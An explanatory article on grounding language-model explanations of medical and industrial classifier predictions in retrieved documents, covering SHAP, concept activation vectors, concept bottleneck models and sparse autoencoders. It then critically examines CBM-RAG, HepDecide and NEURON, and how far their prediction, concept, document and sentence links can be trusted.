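# Using retrieved documents to ground language-model explanations of model predictions, and how reliable the links are

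## What is being explained, and what is retrieval meant to add?

Retrieval-grounded explanation is a method in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A predictive model, such as a classifier of chest X-rays, produces the output to be explained. A search program then searches clinical guidelines, manuals or research papers for passages that match the features or concepts behind the prediction, and a large language model uses the retrieved passages to write an explanation. Most examples come from medicine and industry.

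Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" with a score of 0.85, and a doctor asks why. She may want to know what in the image led the classifier to that label, which can be determined only from the classifier and the image. She may also want to know whether it is a good medical reason for the label, which is a question for the medical literature. A fluent paragraph can easily combine the two answers without distinguishing them.

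### The raw materials of an answer

A feature attribution is a number for each input feature that records how much the feature moved the prediction up or down. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. SHAP starts from a base value, which is the average output one would expect before knowing anything about the input, and divides the distance between that base and the actual output among the features:

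f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output, φ₀ is the base value and each other φ is one feature's share. A feature's effect often depends on which other features are already present, so SHAP averages its effect over every possible order of adding the features. Suppose the base value for pneumonia is 0.20 and only two regions of the film matter, the lower right lung and the border of the heart. The lung region alone brings the output to 0.60, the heart border alone brings it to 0.30, and together they bring it to 0.85. The lung region adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.55 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.475. The same calculation gives the heart border 0.175, and the base value plus both shares equals the output of 0.85.

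Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution has three properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The proof assumes a rule for what the model would output with a feature missing. A program can't simply remove a patch of lung from an X-ray. It has to fill the patch with something, such as the average of the surrounding pixels or patches from other patients' films, and different fillings can give different SHAP values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this choice consequential and notes that the theorem leaves it open.

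The doctor receives a heat map, or a line such as "lower right lung, +0.475", which shows her only where to look. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that pixels in isolation give no relevant clue to an image classifier's decision.

A concept activation vector expresses the answer in terms people already use. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, build one from examples. For the pneumonia case, an analyst would collect a set of X-rays that show consolidation, a dense opaque area in the lung, and a set of random X-rays. The analyst would run both sets through the pneumonia classifier and record the activations of one internal layer, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them,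 pointing towards the consolidation examples.

This direction yields two numbers for the doctor's film. The concept score measures how closely the film's activations line up with the direction. The sensitivity is S = ∇h · v, where h is the classifier's pneumonia output as a function of the layer's activations, ∇h is its gradient and v is the vector. It measures how fast the pneumonia output would rise if the activations moved a little towards consolidation. A film can have a high concept score and still have a sensitivity near zero. Kim and colleagues also compute a class-wide figure, the TCAV score, which is the fraction of all images in a class with positive sensitivity. From a TCAV score of 0.9, the doctor could learn something about how the classifier handles pneumonia films in general, but nothing definite about her patient. Because even a randomly chosen set of images produces a vector,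 Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

In a concept bottleneck model, the concepts are part of the prediction itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the prediction as ŷ = f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concept scores and f computes the label from those scores alone. For the doctor's X-ray, the scores might be consolidation 0.9, fluid around the lung 0.1 and fracture 0.0, giving pneumonia 0.85. She can then change a score to test its effect. If setting consolidation to zero drops pneumonia to 0.25, the label depended on the consolidation score. The drawback is that people have to label the concepts in the training images. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses a chest X-ray collection with 13 yes-or-no attributes,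 some of which a layperson could recognise (a fracture, a support device) and some of which need a radiologist. CBM-RAG combines this kind of model with document search.

Koh and colleagues give two warnings about such edits. An edit means little if the score labeled "consolidation" does not track real consolidation. An edit also shows only how the model responds to a changed score, not how the disease would respond to a change in the patient's body. In their example, a model may predict arthritis well from swelling in the knee because the two occur together, even if swelling does not cause arthritis and inducing it in a healthy patient would not bring on the disease.

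Most classifiers have no such bottleneck, and their individual neurons are poor substitutes for one. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual hypothesis, which is that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions, so one neuron may fire for many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to undo this overlap. It rewrites the activations x as a much longer list of features h, few of them active at once, and then rebuilds x from the list. Its basic training loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt x. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero. Some designs enforce sparsity directly. *CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), for example, keeps only the 32 largest of 15,000 activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly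 Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early application of the technique to language models, and radiology groups have since adopted it.

For the doctor's film, a sparse autoencoder gives something like "feature 4,012 active, strength 3.1". Tang and colleagues point out that we know when such a feature activates but not what it represents, so its name has to come from elsewhere. Abdulaal and colleagues give a language model the radiologists' reports for the images that activate a feature most and ask it for a description. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) had CT and MRI images without reports, so they gave a vision-language model the images themselves, with metadata such as the imaging plane and the anatomy present. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model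 with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They obtained names such as "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" for some features, but many others remained uninterpretable. They showed the naming model only text, because other researchers had questioned whether general-purpose models of that family could interpret chest X-rays reliably. The name of a sparse feature is therefore a second model's guess, and any search that starts from the name depends on that guess being right.

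### Why add documents

None of these outputs is an explanation that a doctor could use as it stands. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which concerns energy systems, likewise argues that a SHAP plot may show that a feature pushed the prediction up, but that readers need domain and technical knowledge to work out what the contributions mean overall. In *Usable XAI*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe that an explanation that satisfies a technical audience may be of little value to anyone else, and suggest using language models to put the numbers into ordinary language.

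The cautious version of that idea restricts the language model to describing the numbers. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods on text classifiers, uses the language model only to put importance scores into words, because the language model's own account of a classifier's decision can be unfaithful. For the X-ray, this approach would give a sentence such as "The lower right lung raised the pneumonia score more than any other region." The sentence is accurate, but it doesn't explain what a dense patch in the lower right lung has to do with pneumonia, or what else could cause the patch, because a table of attributions doesn't contain that medical information.

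The language model could supply the missing medical knowledge from memory, meaning what it stored in its parameters during training, but the doctor would then have nothing to check the sentence against. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) note that language models relying on memory alone may produce "hallucinations" (fluent statements with no basis), and that their stored knowledge is hard to revise or expand. Their remedy, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the language model's input before the model writes.

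The search usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images. A trained encoder produces them so that similar items lie close together. Lewis and colleagues use one encoder for queries and another for passages, and score each pair by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. With toy lists of two numbers (real embeddings have hundreds), a query about consolidation at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 against a passage on lung infection at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 against a passage on hospital billing at (0.1, 0.9). Because the score measures closeness, a passage on the same subject as a claim can score high without giving any reason to believe the claim.

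*Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that most systems follow. Software cuts the documents into chunks, turns each chunk into an embedding and stores the embeddings in a database. When a query arrives, the system embeds it the same way and fetches the chunks that match best. It places them in the language model's prompt, or in some systems trains the model further on them, and the model writes its answer. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and retrieved five or ten per query during training. A hospital might use its pneumonia guideline and a few hundred radiology papers. When a new edition of the guideline came out, the hospital could replace the old one without retraining anything, and the doctor could read the cited passage.

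### Three links and three questions

Between the classifier's output and the text on the doctor's screen there are three links, each of them a claim that could be wrong.

- **Prediction to concept:** the label "pneumonia" depended on consolidation. The evidence is an attribution, a sensitivity, an edit to a bottleneck score or a named sparse feature.
- **Concept to document:** this passage of the guideline bears on consolidation and on its relation to pneumonia. The evidence is usually a similarity score.
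- **Document to sentence:** the sentence in the explanation says what the passage says. The evidence is often just the citation that the language model has attached.

Ni and colleagues warn that errors at different stages of RAG can compound and become hard to trace. Explaining a prediction adds an earlier source of error, the predictive model. If a naming model mistakes collapsed lung for consolidation, the search will find good passages about the wrong condition. The language model can also draw on what it learned in training while it writes. Lewis and colleagues noticed that their system used a retrieved document to begin the title of a Hemingway novel and could then finish the title without depending on any particular document. In a medical explanation, the concern is post-rationalization, where the model produces a statement first and attaches a passage to it afterwards.

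A reader can put three questions to the finished explanation. Did the model use this concept? Is the claim about the domain true? Does the cited passage support the claim, in the sense that a careful reader of the passage alone would accept it? The answers can come apart in any combination. Suppose the doctor receives this:

> The classifier labelled this X-ray as pneumonia because it shows consolidation in the lower right lung. Consolidation on a chest X-ray is a common sign of pneumonia (hospital guideline, section 3).

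The film does show consolidation, and the medical claim is true. Section 3 of the guideline says nearly the same thing. But suppose the classifier is a concept bottleneck model. Setting its consolidation score to zero lowers the pneumonia score only from 0.85 to 0.84, while setting its support devices score to zero lowers it to 0.30. In that case, the classifier was responding to a breathing tube, perhaps because many of the pneumonia patients in its training data were in intensive care and had one. The explanation is medically true and supported by the guideline, but it is wrong about which concept the model used.

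This failure is hard to catch from the text alone. A doctor who follows the citation will find it sound, and she may then trust the classifier more, even though it will mislabel the next patient who has a tube and healthy lungs. A better guideline or a more closely matched passage would not help her, because a guideline about pneumonia can't be evidence of what happens inside this classifier.

Small changes to the example produce the other failures. If the classifier had relied on consolidation but the explanation cited a section on positioning patients for an X-ray, the only failure would be that the cited passage didn't support the explanation. If the explanation claimed that consolidation always means pneumonia and cited an old textbook that says so, the passage would support the claim, but the claim would be false because bleeding into the lung can look the same.

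People can test these questions separately, but it is easy to mistake a test of one for a test of another. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract each feature's rank, direction of influence and value from a written explanation, and then compares these with the SHAP table behind it. An explanation with no mismatches is judged "100% faithful to the SHAP table". This check uses no domain documents and covers only the step from table to text. Whether the table describes the predictive model correctly still depends on how SHAP handled the missing features. FEVER, a fact-checking task on which Lewis and colleagues tried their system, tests whether a system can tell if Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information. It involves no predictive model to explain. A system could do well on both tests and still give the doctor the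 paragraph about consolidation if the SHAP table had attributed the prediction to the wrong region.

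## How does a concept score lead to a document?

CBM-RAG, built by researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), uses a concept bottleneck model and a document search to turn a chest X-ray into a written radiology report. *Towards Interpretable Radiology Report Generation via Concept Bottlenecks using a Multi-Agentic RAG* (Alam, Srivastav and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas and test results, which the researchers presented in April 2025 at ECIR, a conference on information retrieval. *CBM-RAG* (Alam, Srivastav and colleagues, 2025) describes an interactive version that lets a doctor edit the concept scores before the program writes the report. The two papers explain most of the steps from X-ray to report, but they are vaguest about how the concepts are linked to documents.

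### From the image to concept scores

CBM-RAG takes its concepts from GPT-4, so it avoids the hand labelling that Koh and colleagues' models needed. GPT-4 supplies 20 visual descriptors for each of three classes: COVID-19, pneumonia and normal. The prompts follow those of Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), who asked GPT-4 which visual attributes help to recognise a given disease in a chest X-ray (*Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*). GPT-4's answers included "peripheral ground-glass opacities" (hazy patches towards the edges of the lungs) for COVID-19 and "clear lung fields with no opacities" for a normal film.

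Yan and colleagues also tested whether a language model is a good source of radiology concepts. On four of five datasets, GPT-4's concepts gave higher accuracy than descriptions written by radiologists, though the difference was less than half a point on three of the five. A radiologist who compared the lists preferred GPT-4's for style and coverage.

The list limits what any later explanation can mention. A breathing tube is not a sign of pneumonia, so GPT-4 is unlikely to include it. If the image features respond to tubes, they can affect the label only through another concept's score, and the search will then look for documents about that concept.

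CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, turns the film into embeddings, one for each part of the image. Mistral Embed, a general text embedding model, turns each concept's name into another embedding. The program then compares the two with cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which Lewis and colleagues use as their retrieval score. The denominator divides it by the lengths of the two vectors, so the cosine depends only on their directions and always lies between −1 and 1. A query embedded at (0.9, 0.1) and a passage embedded at (0.8, 0.2) have a dot product of 0.74 and a cosine of 0.99. Doubling every number in the passage's embedding would double the dot product to 1.48 but leave the cosine at 0.99.

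For each concept j, the program computes the cosine with every part i of the image and keeps the largest value, a step called max pooling:

sⱼ = maxᵢ cos(Vᵢ, tⱼ)

Here Vᵢ is the embedding of one part of the film and tⱼ is the embedding of the concept's name. If "consolidation" has cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 with three parts of a film, its concept score is the maximum, 0.7. Taking the maximum suits a finding that fills a small area, but it lets one stray patch determine the score. Yan and colleagues preferred the average, which would be 0.33 here, and found that it worked well, especially when the test images differed a lot from the training images. Alam and colleagues don't report a comparison. The interactive version also shows each concept's cosines before pooling as a heat map, so a doctor can see which part of the film produced the score.

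Finally, the program rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

### From concept scores to a label

A single linear layer turns the rescaled scores into a label. It has one weight for each pairing of a class with a concept, and it learns the weights from labelled films. The total for class c, and the probability that follows from it, are:

z_c = Σⱼ W_cⱼ eⱼ

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here eⱼ is the rescaled score of concept j and W_cⱼ is its weight for class c. The contribution of a concept to a class is its own term in the sum, W_cⱼ × eⱼ. Suppose there are only three concepts, and a doctor's film scores 0.9 for consolidation, 0.4 for ground-glass opacity and 0.1 for clear lung fields. With made-up weights, the calculation looks like this:

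| Class | Consolidation | Ground-glass opacity | Clear lung fields | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 3.0 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | −2.0 × 0.1 = −0.2 | 2.7 | 68% |
| COVID-19 | 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2 | −2.0 × 0.1 = −0.2 | 1.9 | 31% |
| Normal | −2.0 × 0.9 = −1.8 | −1.0 × 0.4 = −0.4 | 4.0 × 0.1 = 0.4 | −1.8 | 1% |

The label is pneumonia, and nearly all of its total comes from consolidation. The contributions add up exactly to the total, so this part of the explanation involves no estimation. However, it covers only the last layer and does not show whether the number named "consolidation" tracks real consolidation.

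Alam and colleagues' interactive version lists the concepts by the size of their contributions, ignoring the sign, and the doctor can change any score. If she lowers the consolidation score from 0.9 to 0.2, the total falls to 0.6 for pneumonia and to 1.2 for COVID-19. The label changes to COVID-19, and the program then searches a different set of documents.

### From the label to a document

Alam and colleagues collected documents on each class from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), embedded them with an OpenAI model and stored the embeddings in a database. Five agents carry out the remaining steps. An agent is a language model with an assigned role and, in some cases, tools such as a search function. Three are retrieval agents, one for each class. They use ReAct, a method in which the language model alternates between writing out a step of reasoning and calling a tool.

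The predicted label determines which retrieval agent starts. For the doctor's film it is the pneumonia agent, which fetches every document whose similarity to a query q reaches a threshold τ:

D_C = { dⱼ : sim(vⱼ, q) ≥ τ }

Here vⱼ is the embedding of document dⱼ, and D_C is the set of documents fetched for class C. Suppose the query is "consolidation in pneumonia" and the collection holds two passages. Passage A explains that pneumonia often appears on an X-ray as consolidation or ground-glass opacity, and its similarity to the query is 0.82. Passage B explains who should have a pneumonia vaccine, and its similarity is 0.71. A threshold of 0.75 admits only passage A. A threshold of 0.70 also admits passage B, which is about pneumonia but doesn't mention X-rays. A threshold of 0.85 admits neither, so the language model must rely on what it learned in training or stop.

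Lewis and colleagues fetched a fixed number of passages for each query, which always produces something to cite, even if the collection contains nothing relevant. A similarity threshold allows for an empty result, which is an advantage if the threshold is well chosen. No value suits every system, because embedding models differ in how high they score unrelated texts. A similarity of 0.75 also does not mean a 75% chance that the passage is relevant. Alam and colleagues don't report the value of their threshold τ, how they chose it, or which similarity function they used.

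They also leave the query q undefined, which is a larger gap. In the formulas, the concept scores determine the label, the label determines which agent is used, and that agent searches with q. If q contains only the name of the disease, two X-rays with the same label but quite different concepts will receive the same documents, and an X-ray with the wrong label will receive documents about the wrong disease. The demonstration paper suggests a closer connection. It describes a "Radiologist Agent" that interprets the concepts using the retrieval agents and queries the NIH database. The concept names probably enter the query at this point, but the paper doesn't show how, and a name alone would leave out the concept's score. In the example, "clear lung fields" counted slightly against pneumonia, but a search for those words would return passages about healthy lungs.

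The concepts appear explicitly in the next formula. The radiologist agent gives each concept cₖ an influence score based on the retrieved documents:

sₖ = influence(cₖ, D_C)

Alam and colleagues say only that the function assesses "relevance and diagnostic significance". It may just be a language model's answer to a prompt. Its inputs are a concept and a set of documents. They do not include the concept's contribution to the prediction, although Alam and colleagues say elsewhere that the report step uses the contributions.

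This omission could change the explanation. Passage A mentions both consolidation and ground-glass opacity as signs of pneumonia, so the radiologist agent could reasonably give both an influence of 0.9. But consolidation contributed 2.7 to the classifier's pneumonia total, while ground-glass opacity contributed 0.2. A report that presented the two as equal reasons for the label would misrepresent the classifier, even though it matched the passage. The word "influence" makes this mistake easier because a reader would naturally take it to mean influence on the prediction.

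A writer agent then composes the report from the influence scores. The whole sequence is:

y = A_W(A_R(A_C(q, Q)))

Here Q is the database, A_C is the retrieval agent for the class, A_R is the radiologist agent and A_W is the writer agent. Taken literally, this notation means the writer receives only a list of numbers. In practice it must also receive some text, but the papers don't specify whether this is the retrieved passages or the radiologist agent's summary of them. If it is the summary, the writer could cite a document that was never in its prompt.

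The interactive version also accepts the doctor's own files, including PDFs, slides and recordings, which a speech recognition model transcribes. A report can therefore draw on the patient's history, which may improve the report. But the classifier's only input is the film, so nothing in the history can be a reason for the label.

### Can the program compare a film with a word?

Every later step depends on the cosine between the embeddings of part of a film and a concept's name. A program can compute a cosine for any two lists of the same length, but the result measures how well the film matches the concept only if the image and text encoders arrange their embeddings in the same way. Training usually aligns them. Yan and colleagues took both embeddings from BioViL, a medical vision-language model whose encoders learned from paired images and texts, so the embedding of a film that shows consolidation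 is close to the embedding of the word "consolidation". *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024), which reproduces some of their results, concludes that a useful concept bottleneck model needs a strong vision-language model for its own domain.

CBM-RAG uses CheXagent for the chest X-rays and Mistral Embed for the text. Other groups trained these two models separately, and neither CBM-RAG paper describes a step that aligns them.

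To see why alignment matters, suppose one text model places "consolidation" at (1, 0) and "clear lung fields" at (0, 1), and a second model swaps the two coordinates of every text. Both models give the same similarity for any two texts, so they are equally good for searching documents. But a patch of film at (0.9, 0.1) has a cosine of 0.99 with "consolidation" in the first model and 0.11 in the second. Training on text alone does not favor the arrangement that fits CheXagent.

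Real embeddings are much longer, and a mismatch would probably produce noise. Two randomly oriented vectors of 1,024 numbers usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 could then make tiny differences between them look like the difference between strong and weak findings.

Even within CheXagent, a trained network has to connect the image encoder to the language model. In *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Chen, Varma and colleagues (2024) report that the encoder's features have 1,024 numbers and the language model works with 2,560. They trained a small network on about 1.05 million image-text pairs to translate from one to the other. *CheXalign* (2024) describes an earlier version of CheXagent with a different image encoder, connected to the language model Mistral-7B. Alam and colleagues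 don't state which version they used. Coming from the same company does not by itself give Mistral-7B and Mistral Embed a common embedding space.

The papers may leave out an alignment step. Alam and colleagues say they follow the earlier label-free concept bottleneck model, which learns a projection matrix between image features and concepts. DFKI also writes in its summary of the work that the system learns "a concept matrix" that maps visual features to concepts, but the published formulas contain no such matrix. The code that Alam and colleagues released with the demonstration might show whether the system uses one.

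Good accuracy doesn't show that each score measures the concept it is named after, because the last layer learns its weights from the labels. Even if the concept embeddings pointed in arbitrary directions, the scores would still carry some information about the film, and the layer could learn that a high seventh score goes with pneumonia, whatever that score is called. One useful control would be to replace the concept embeddings with random vectors and retrain the last layer. If accuracy stayed about the same, the concept names would have added nothing to it. Alam and colleagues report no such control, so we can't safely assume that a search for "consolidation" concerns anything the classifier found in the film.

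### The classifier's results

Alam and colleagues tested the system on COVID-QU, a set of 33,920 chest X-rays compiled by Qatar University. It contains 11,956 X-rays showing COVID-19, 11,263 showing pneumonia and 10,701 normal ones. The classifier reached 81% accuracy. They list accuracies of 78% for Yan and colleagues' concept model, 72% for the label-free model, 78% for BioViL's image features without concepts and 47% for CLIP, a general vision-language model.

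The lead is less certain than it looks. Except for CLIP's, the comparison figures match Yan and colleagues' published results after rounding, so Alam and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the systems again. Yan and colleagues also report 79.09% for another concept model, Post-Hoc CBM, which Alam and colleagues leave out. Yan and colleagues describe the dataset as including a "lung opacity" class, which is not among CBM-RAG's three, so the two groups may not have tested on the same images. Still, the result suggests that a concept layer need not reduce accuracy much.

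Yan and colleagues also ran a harder kind of test. In one training set, all the normal films came from patients aged 16 or under and all the abnormal films came from patients aged 70 or over. The test set reversed the pattern. A classifier that used BioViL's image features scored 9.4%, because it had mostly learned to tell young patients from old ones. The concept version scored 50.7% but still misclassified about half the films. Alam and colleagues report no comparable test for CBM-RAG. If their classifier picked up on a patient's age or hospital, the contributions would still be labelled as medical findings, and the search would fetch documents about those findings.

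In one of two further tests of the concept scores, the removal test, Alam and colleagues removed concept contributions in descending order of size, in ascending order and at random. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the largest first, which they take to confirm that the model predicts from the concept contributions. The conclusion is right, but a linear layer more or less guarantees it. The total for a class is the sum of its contributions, so removing the largest terms will usually change it most. The test would probably give the same result if the concept names were shuffled.

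The correction test used films that the model had misclassified. Correcting the three or four concepts with the largest contributions was enough to raise accuracy significantly. This is encouraging for a doctor who wants to correct a prediction by hand. But the paper describes the dataset only by its three class labels and doesn't explain where the correct concept values came from. If they were derived from each film's known class, an improvement would be almost automatic.

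### The reports' results

To evaluate the reports, Alam and colleagues compared the full multi-agent system with two alternatives. One was a single-agent RAG system, in which one agent both retrieves the documents and writes the report. The other was GPT-4. Five language models (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, LLaVA and GPT-3.5 Turbo) rated the reports on five criteria, and these are their average ratings:

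| Criterion | GPT-4 | Single-agent RAG | Multi-agent RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Correctness | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Clinical usefulness | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The multi-agent system has the best average on every criterion, but Llama 3.1, one of the judges, rated GPT-4 equal to it on two criteria and higher on the other three.

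The judges rated each report against a reference report generated by Dragonfly-Med, another vision-language model, not written by a radiologist. The ratings therefore partly measure agreement with Dragonfly-Med, and a report could lose marks for correctly describing a finding that Dragonfly-Med had missed.

The single-agent column is more useful for judging what the documents add. Single-agent RAG beat GPT-4 on one criterion, by 0.01, tied on another and did worse on the remaining three. Alam and colleagues mention retrieval when describing the single agent but not the GPT-4 baseline, so the baseline probably had none. If so, adding document search with one agent brought no clear benefit, and the gain appeared only when they divided the work among several agents. That gain could come from the extra prompts and additional rounds of writing. If the baseline did have retrieval, every system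 compared used documents, so the comparison can't be used to measure what they add.

There is no reported test of the multi-agent system with its document search switched off. *RadAgents* (2025) includes this kind of comparison for another multi-agent chest X-ray system, in which retrieval added about 6 to 7 points on a set of benchmark questions. But RadAgents retrieves visual evidence from other images, so that gain is weak evidence of how much retrieving guidelines or NIH pages helps.

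Alam and colleagues also had a group of language models write comments on each report, and GPT-4o used the comments to classify the report as clinically valid or not. The scores were 0.81 for GPT-4, 0.82 for the single agent and 0.85 for the multi-agent system. Alam and colleagues don't state how many reports each score is based on, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of 0.03 is due to chance.

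The multi-agent system came last on a different set of measures. Alam and colleagues turned the reports into embeddings and used four measures to check how well they separated into three groups, one per class. One was the silhouette score, which compares a report's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A higher score means cleaner separation. The single agent scored 0.41, GPT-4 0.37 and the multi-agent system 0.27. The systems ranked in the same order on the other three measures.

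Alam and colleagues argue that the weaker separation is more realistic, because COVID-19 and pneumonia overlap biologically and the reports on normal films still formed a distinct group. They may be right, but they offer this interpretation after seeing the result, and if the multi-agent reports had separated most cleanly, that would presumably have counted in their favour too. Neat groups aren't good evidence of quality, because a program that printed the same paragraph for every pneumonia film would also produce them.

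None of these evaluations examined the retrieved passages. A CBM-RAG report could cite the vaccination passage for its sentence about consolidation and still score highly, because the judges compared it with a reference report and not with its sources. Alam and colleagues don't report how many documents the database held, how many of the retrieved ones were relevant, or whether a passage supported what the report said about a concept. They also report no ratings by radiologists, and the demonstration paper leaves formal usability studies in clinical settings to future work. A later system, *CogRad* (2026), adds a stage that revisits a report when a statement seems weakly grounded, but the evidence it checks is visual.

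## How else can a prediction be tied to domain knowledge?

CBM-RAG needs a layer of named concepts because X-ray pixels have no names. Many predictive models use inputs that already have names, such as a platelet count or the angle of a screw hole, so a designer can link these inputs to documents directly. Other designs search for similar patients, or store the links in advance as a graph of facts. The designs differ mainly in what they use as the search query and in whether anyone can later trace why a particular passage or fact reached the language model.

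### From feature attributions to guidelines

*HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a prototype for doctors who are not liver specialists deciding whether to refer a patient with abnormal blood tests. It has three classifiers that use routine measurements such as platelet count and albumin. One separates steatohepatitis (an inflamed fatty liver) from simple fatty liver, one detects cirrhosis, and one predicts whether a patient with liver cancer will survive for a year.

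For each patient, the program picks the five measurements with the largest SHAP values and flags each as above, within or below its normal range. A search program retrieves guideline passages. A language model then writes the narrative from one structured prompt containing the risk estimates, SHAP values, laboratory results and passages.

The released code cuts 36 PDFs and three text files into passages of 800 characters (roughly 130 words), ranks them by cosine similarity to the query, and puts the top two into the prompt. Tokatlı intended to search only the guidelines of the European and American liver associations, but the collection also contains other reference material, so a retrieved passage may not come from a guideline.

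Tokatlı doesn't explain how a patient's results become a query. In one example, the prototype gave a 50-year-old woman a 77.7% probability of cirrhosis, and SHAP attributed most of it to her low platelet count, which was 57 when the normal range starts at 150. A query such as "low platelet count in cirrhosis" could find a passage explaining that platelets fall when a scarred liver raises the pressure in the vein that feeds it. A query containing only "cirrhosis" might return two passages about diet and cancer screening, and the language model would then have to explain the platelet count from memory. It could probably do so fluently, because Tokatlı also trained one version of it on 4,104 question-and-answer records made from guideline documents.

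In both cases, the only link between the passages and the SHAP values would be that they appear in the same prompt. Tokatlı describes no field that records which passage belongs to which measurement, and two short passages are unlikely to cover all five measurements.

The attributions can also be misread. In Tokatlı's re-analysis of the classifiers, the SHAP values describe a single classifier before calibration, while the reported probabilities come from a calibrated group of classifiers. A positive SHAP value points towards survival for the liver cancer classifier, whereas it points towards disease for the other two. A language model that treated every positive value as a risk factor would get the cancer explanation backwards, even if the retrieved passages were good.

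The published evaluation covers only the predictions. During development, Tokatlı computed text-quality scores, and three liver specialists rated reports without knowing their source, but the project did not keep the records. Tokatlı therefore withdrew those results and makes no claim about the quality of the narratives.

Tokatlı reports each classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.67 for steatohepatitis, 0.81 for cirrhosis and 0.76 for cancer survival. FIB-4, a simple formula that doctors already use, reached 0.92 for cirrhosis on the same patients, but only five of the 121 had cirrhosis, so the comparison is very uncertain. The steatohepatitis classifier labelled every test patient positive at the usual cut-off of 0.5, so an explanation would list five reasons for a label that every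 patient received.

Tokatlı compares HepDecide with five earlier systems. Three search guidelines but have no predictive model for individual patients, and the other two make predictions but have no evaluated guideline search, so there is little evidence on how well prediction and guideline search work together. *Aegis* (2026), which describes a prototype for lung cancer information, warns that retrieving passages does not establish that they are relevant or that the answer represents them accurately. It reports no test of either for its own system.

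Researchers can evaluate the text itself. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Clinical Decision Support in Gait Analysis* (2026) examines explanations of walking measurements from patients with ankle fractures and reports that retrieval raised the score for clinical benefit by 0.60 points. This score reflects whether the rehabilitation advice could help the patient, not whether an explanation correctly describes a predictive model.

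### From feature attributions to a hand-made table

A designer can also write down in advance which source belongs to which feature. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, did this for a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. They compiled a table of thresholds, with supporting papers, for the model's 18 clinical measurements. The row for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, gives a threshold of 43 mg/dL and names the paper it comes from. A doctor who doubted the threshold could look up the paper and correct the row.

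The system retrieves clinical notes by the ID of the patient's intensive-care stay, so it can't return another patient's note just because the wording is similar. It also searches SNOMED CT, a standard medical terminology, but only among the concepts recorded for that stay.

The table documents what clinicians know about the measurement, which may differ from what the model learned. For example, a urea nitrogen of 40 mg/dL is below the threshold but could still have a large positive SHAP score. The explanation should then report that the value raised the predicted risk even though the cited paper sets a higher threshold. A language model might easily leave out this disagreement.

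The full model also receives an input that has no row in the table, an embedding of 32 numbers computed from the patient's SNOMED CT codes. None of these numbers has a meaning of its own. Adding the embedding to one type of classifier raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.75, and adding counts of diagnostic categories raised it to 0.77. The better predictions are therefore harder to explain. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the features mentioned in the narratives carry 94% of the attribution, but this figure excludes the embedding.

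They did evaluate the narratives, using a language model as the judge. It compared them with a plain text version of the SHAP values on four criteria, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Criterion | SHAP text | Narrative with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Plausibility | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Usefulness | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Sensemaking | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The average rose from 0.56 to 0.81. The narratives became much easier to use but hardly more faithful to the model's inputs and attributions. The scores are averages over 30 runs with the same patient data and retrieved evidence, so they reflect how much the wording varies between runs and give little evidence of how the system performs across patients. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the language model still added outside information, despite having five sources of evidence and explicit rules against doing so.

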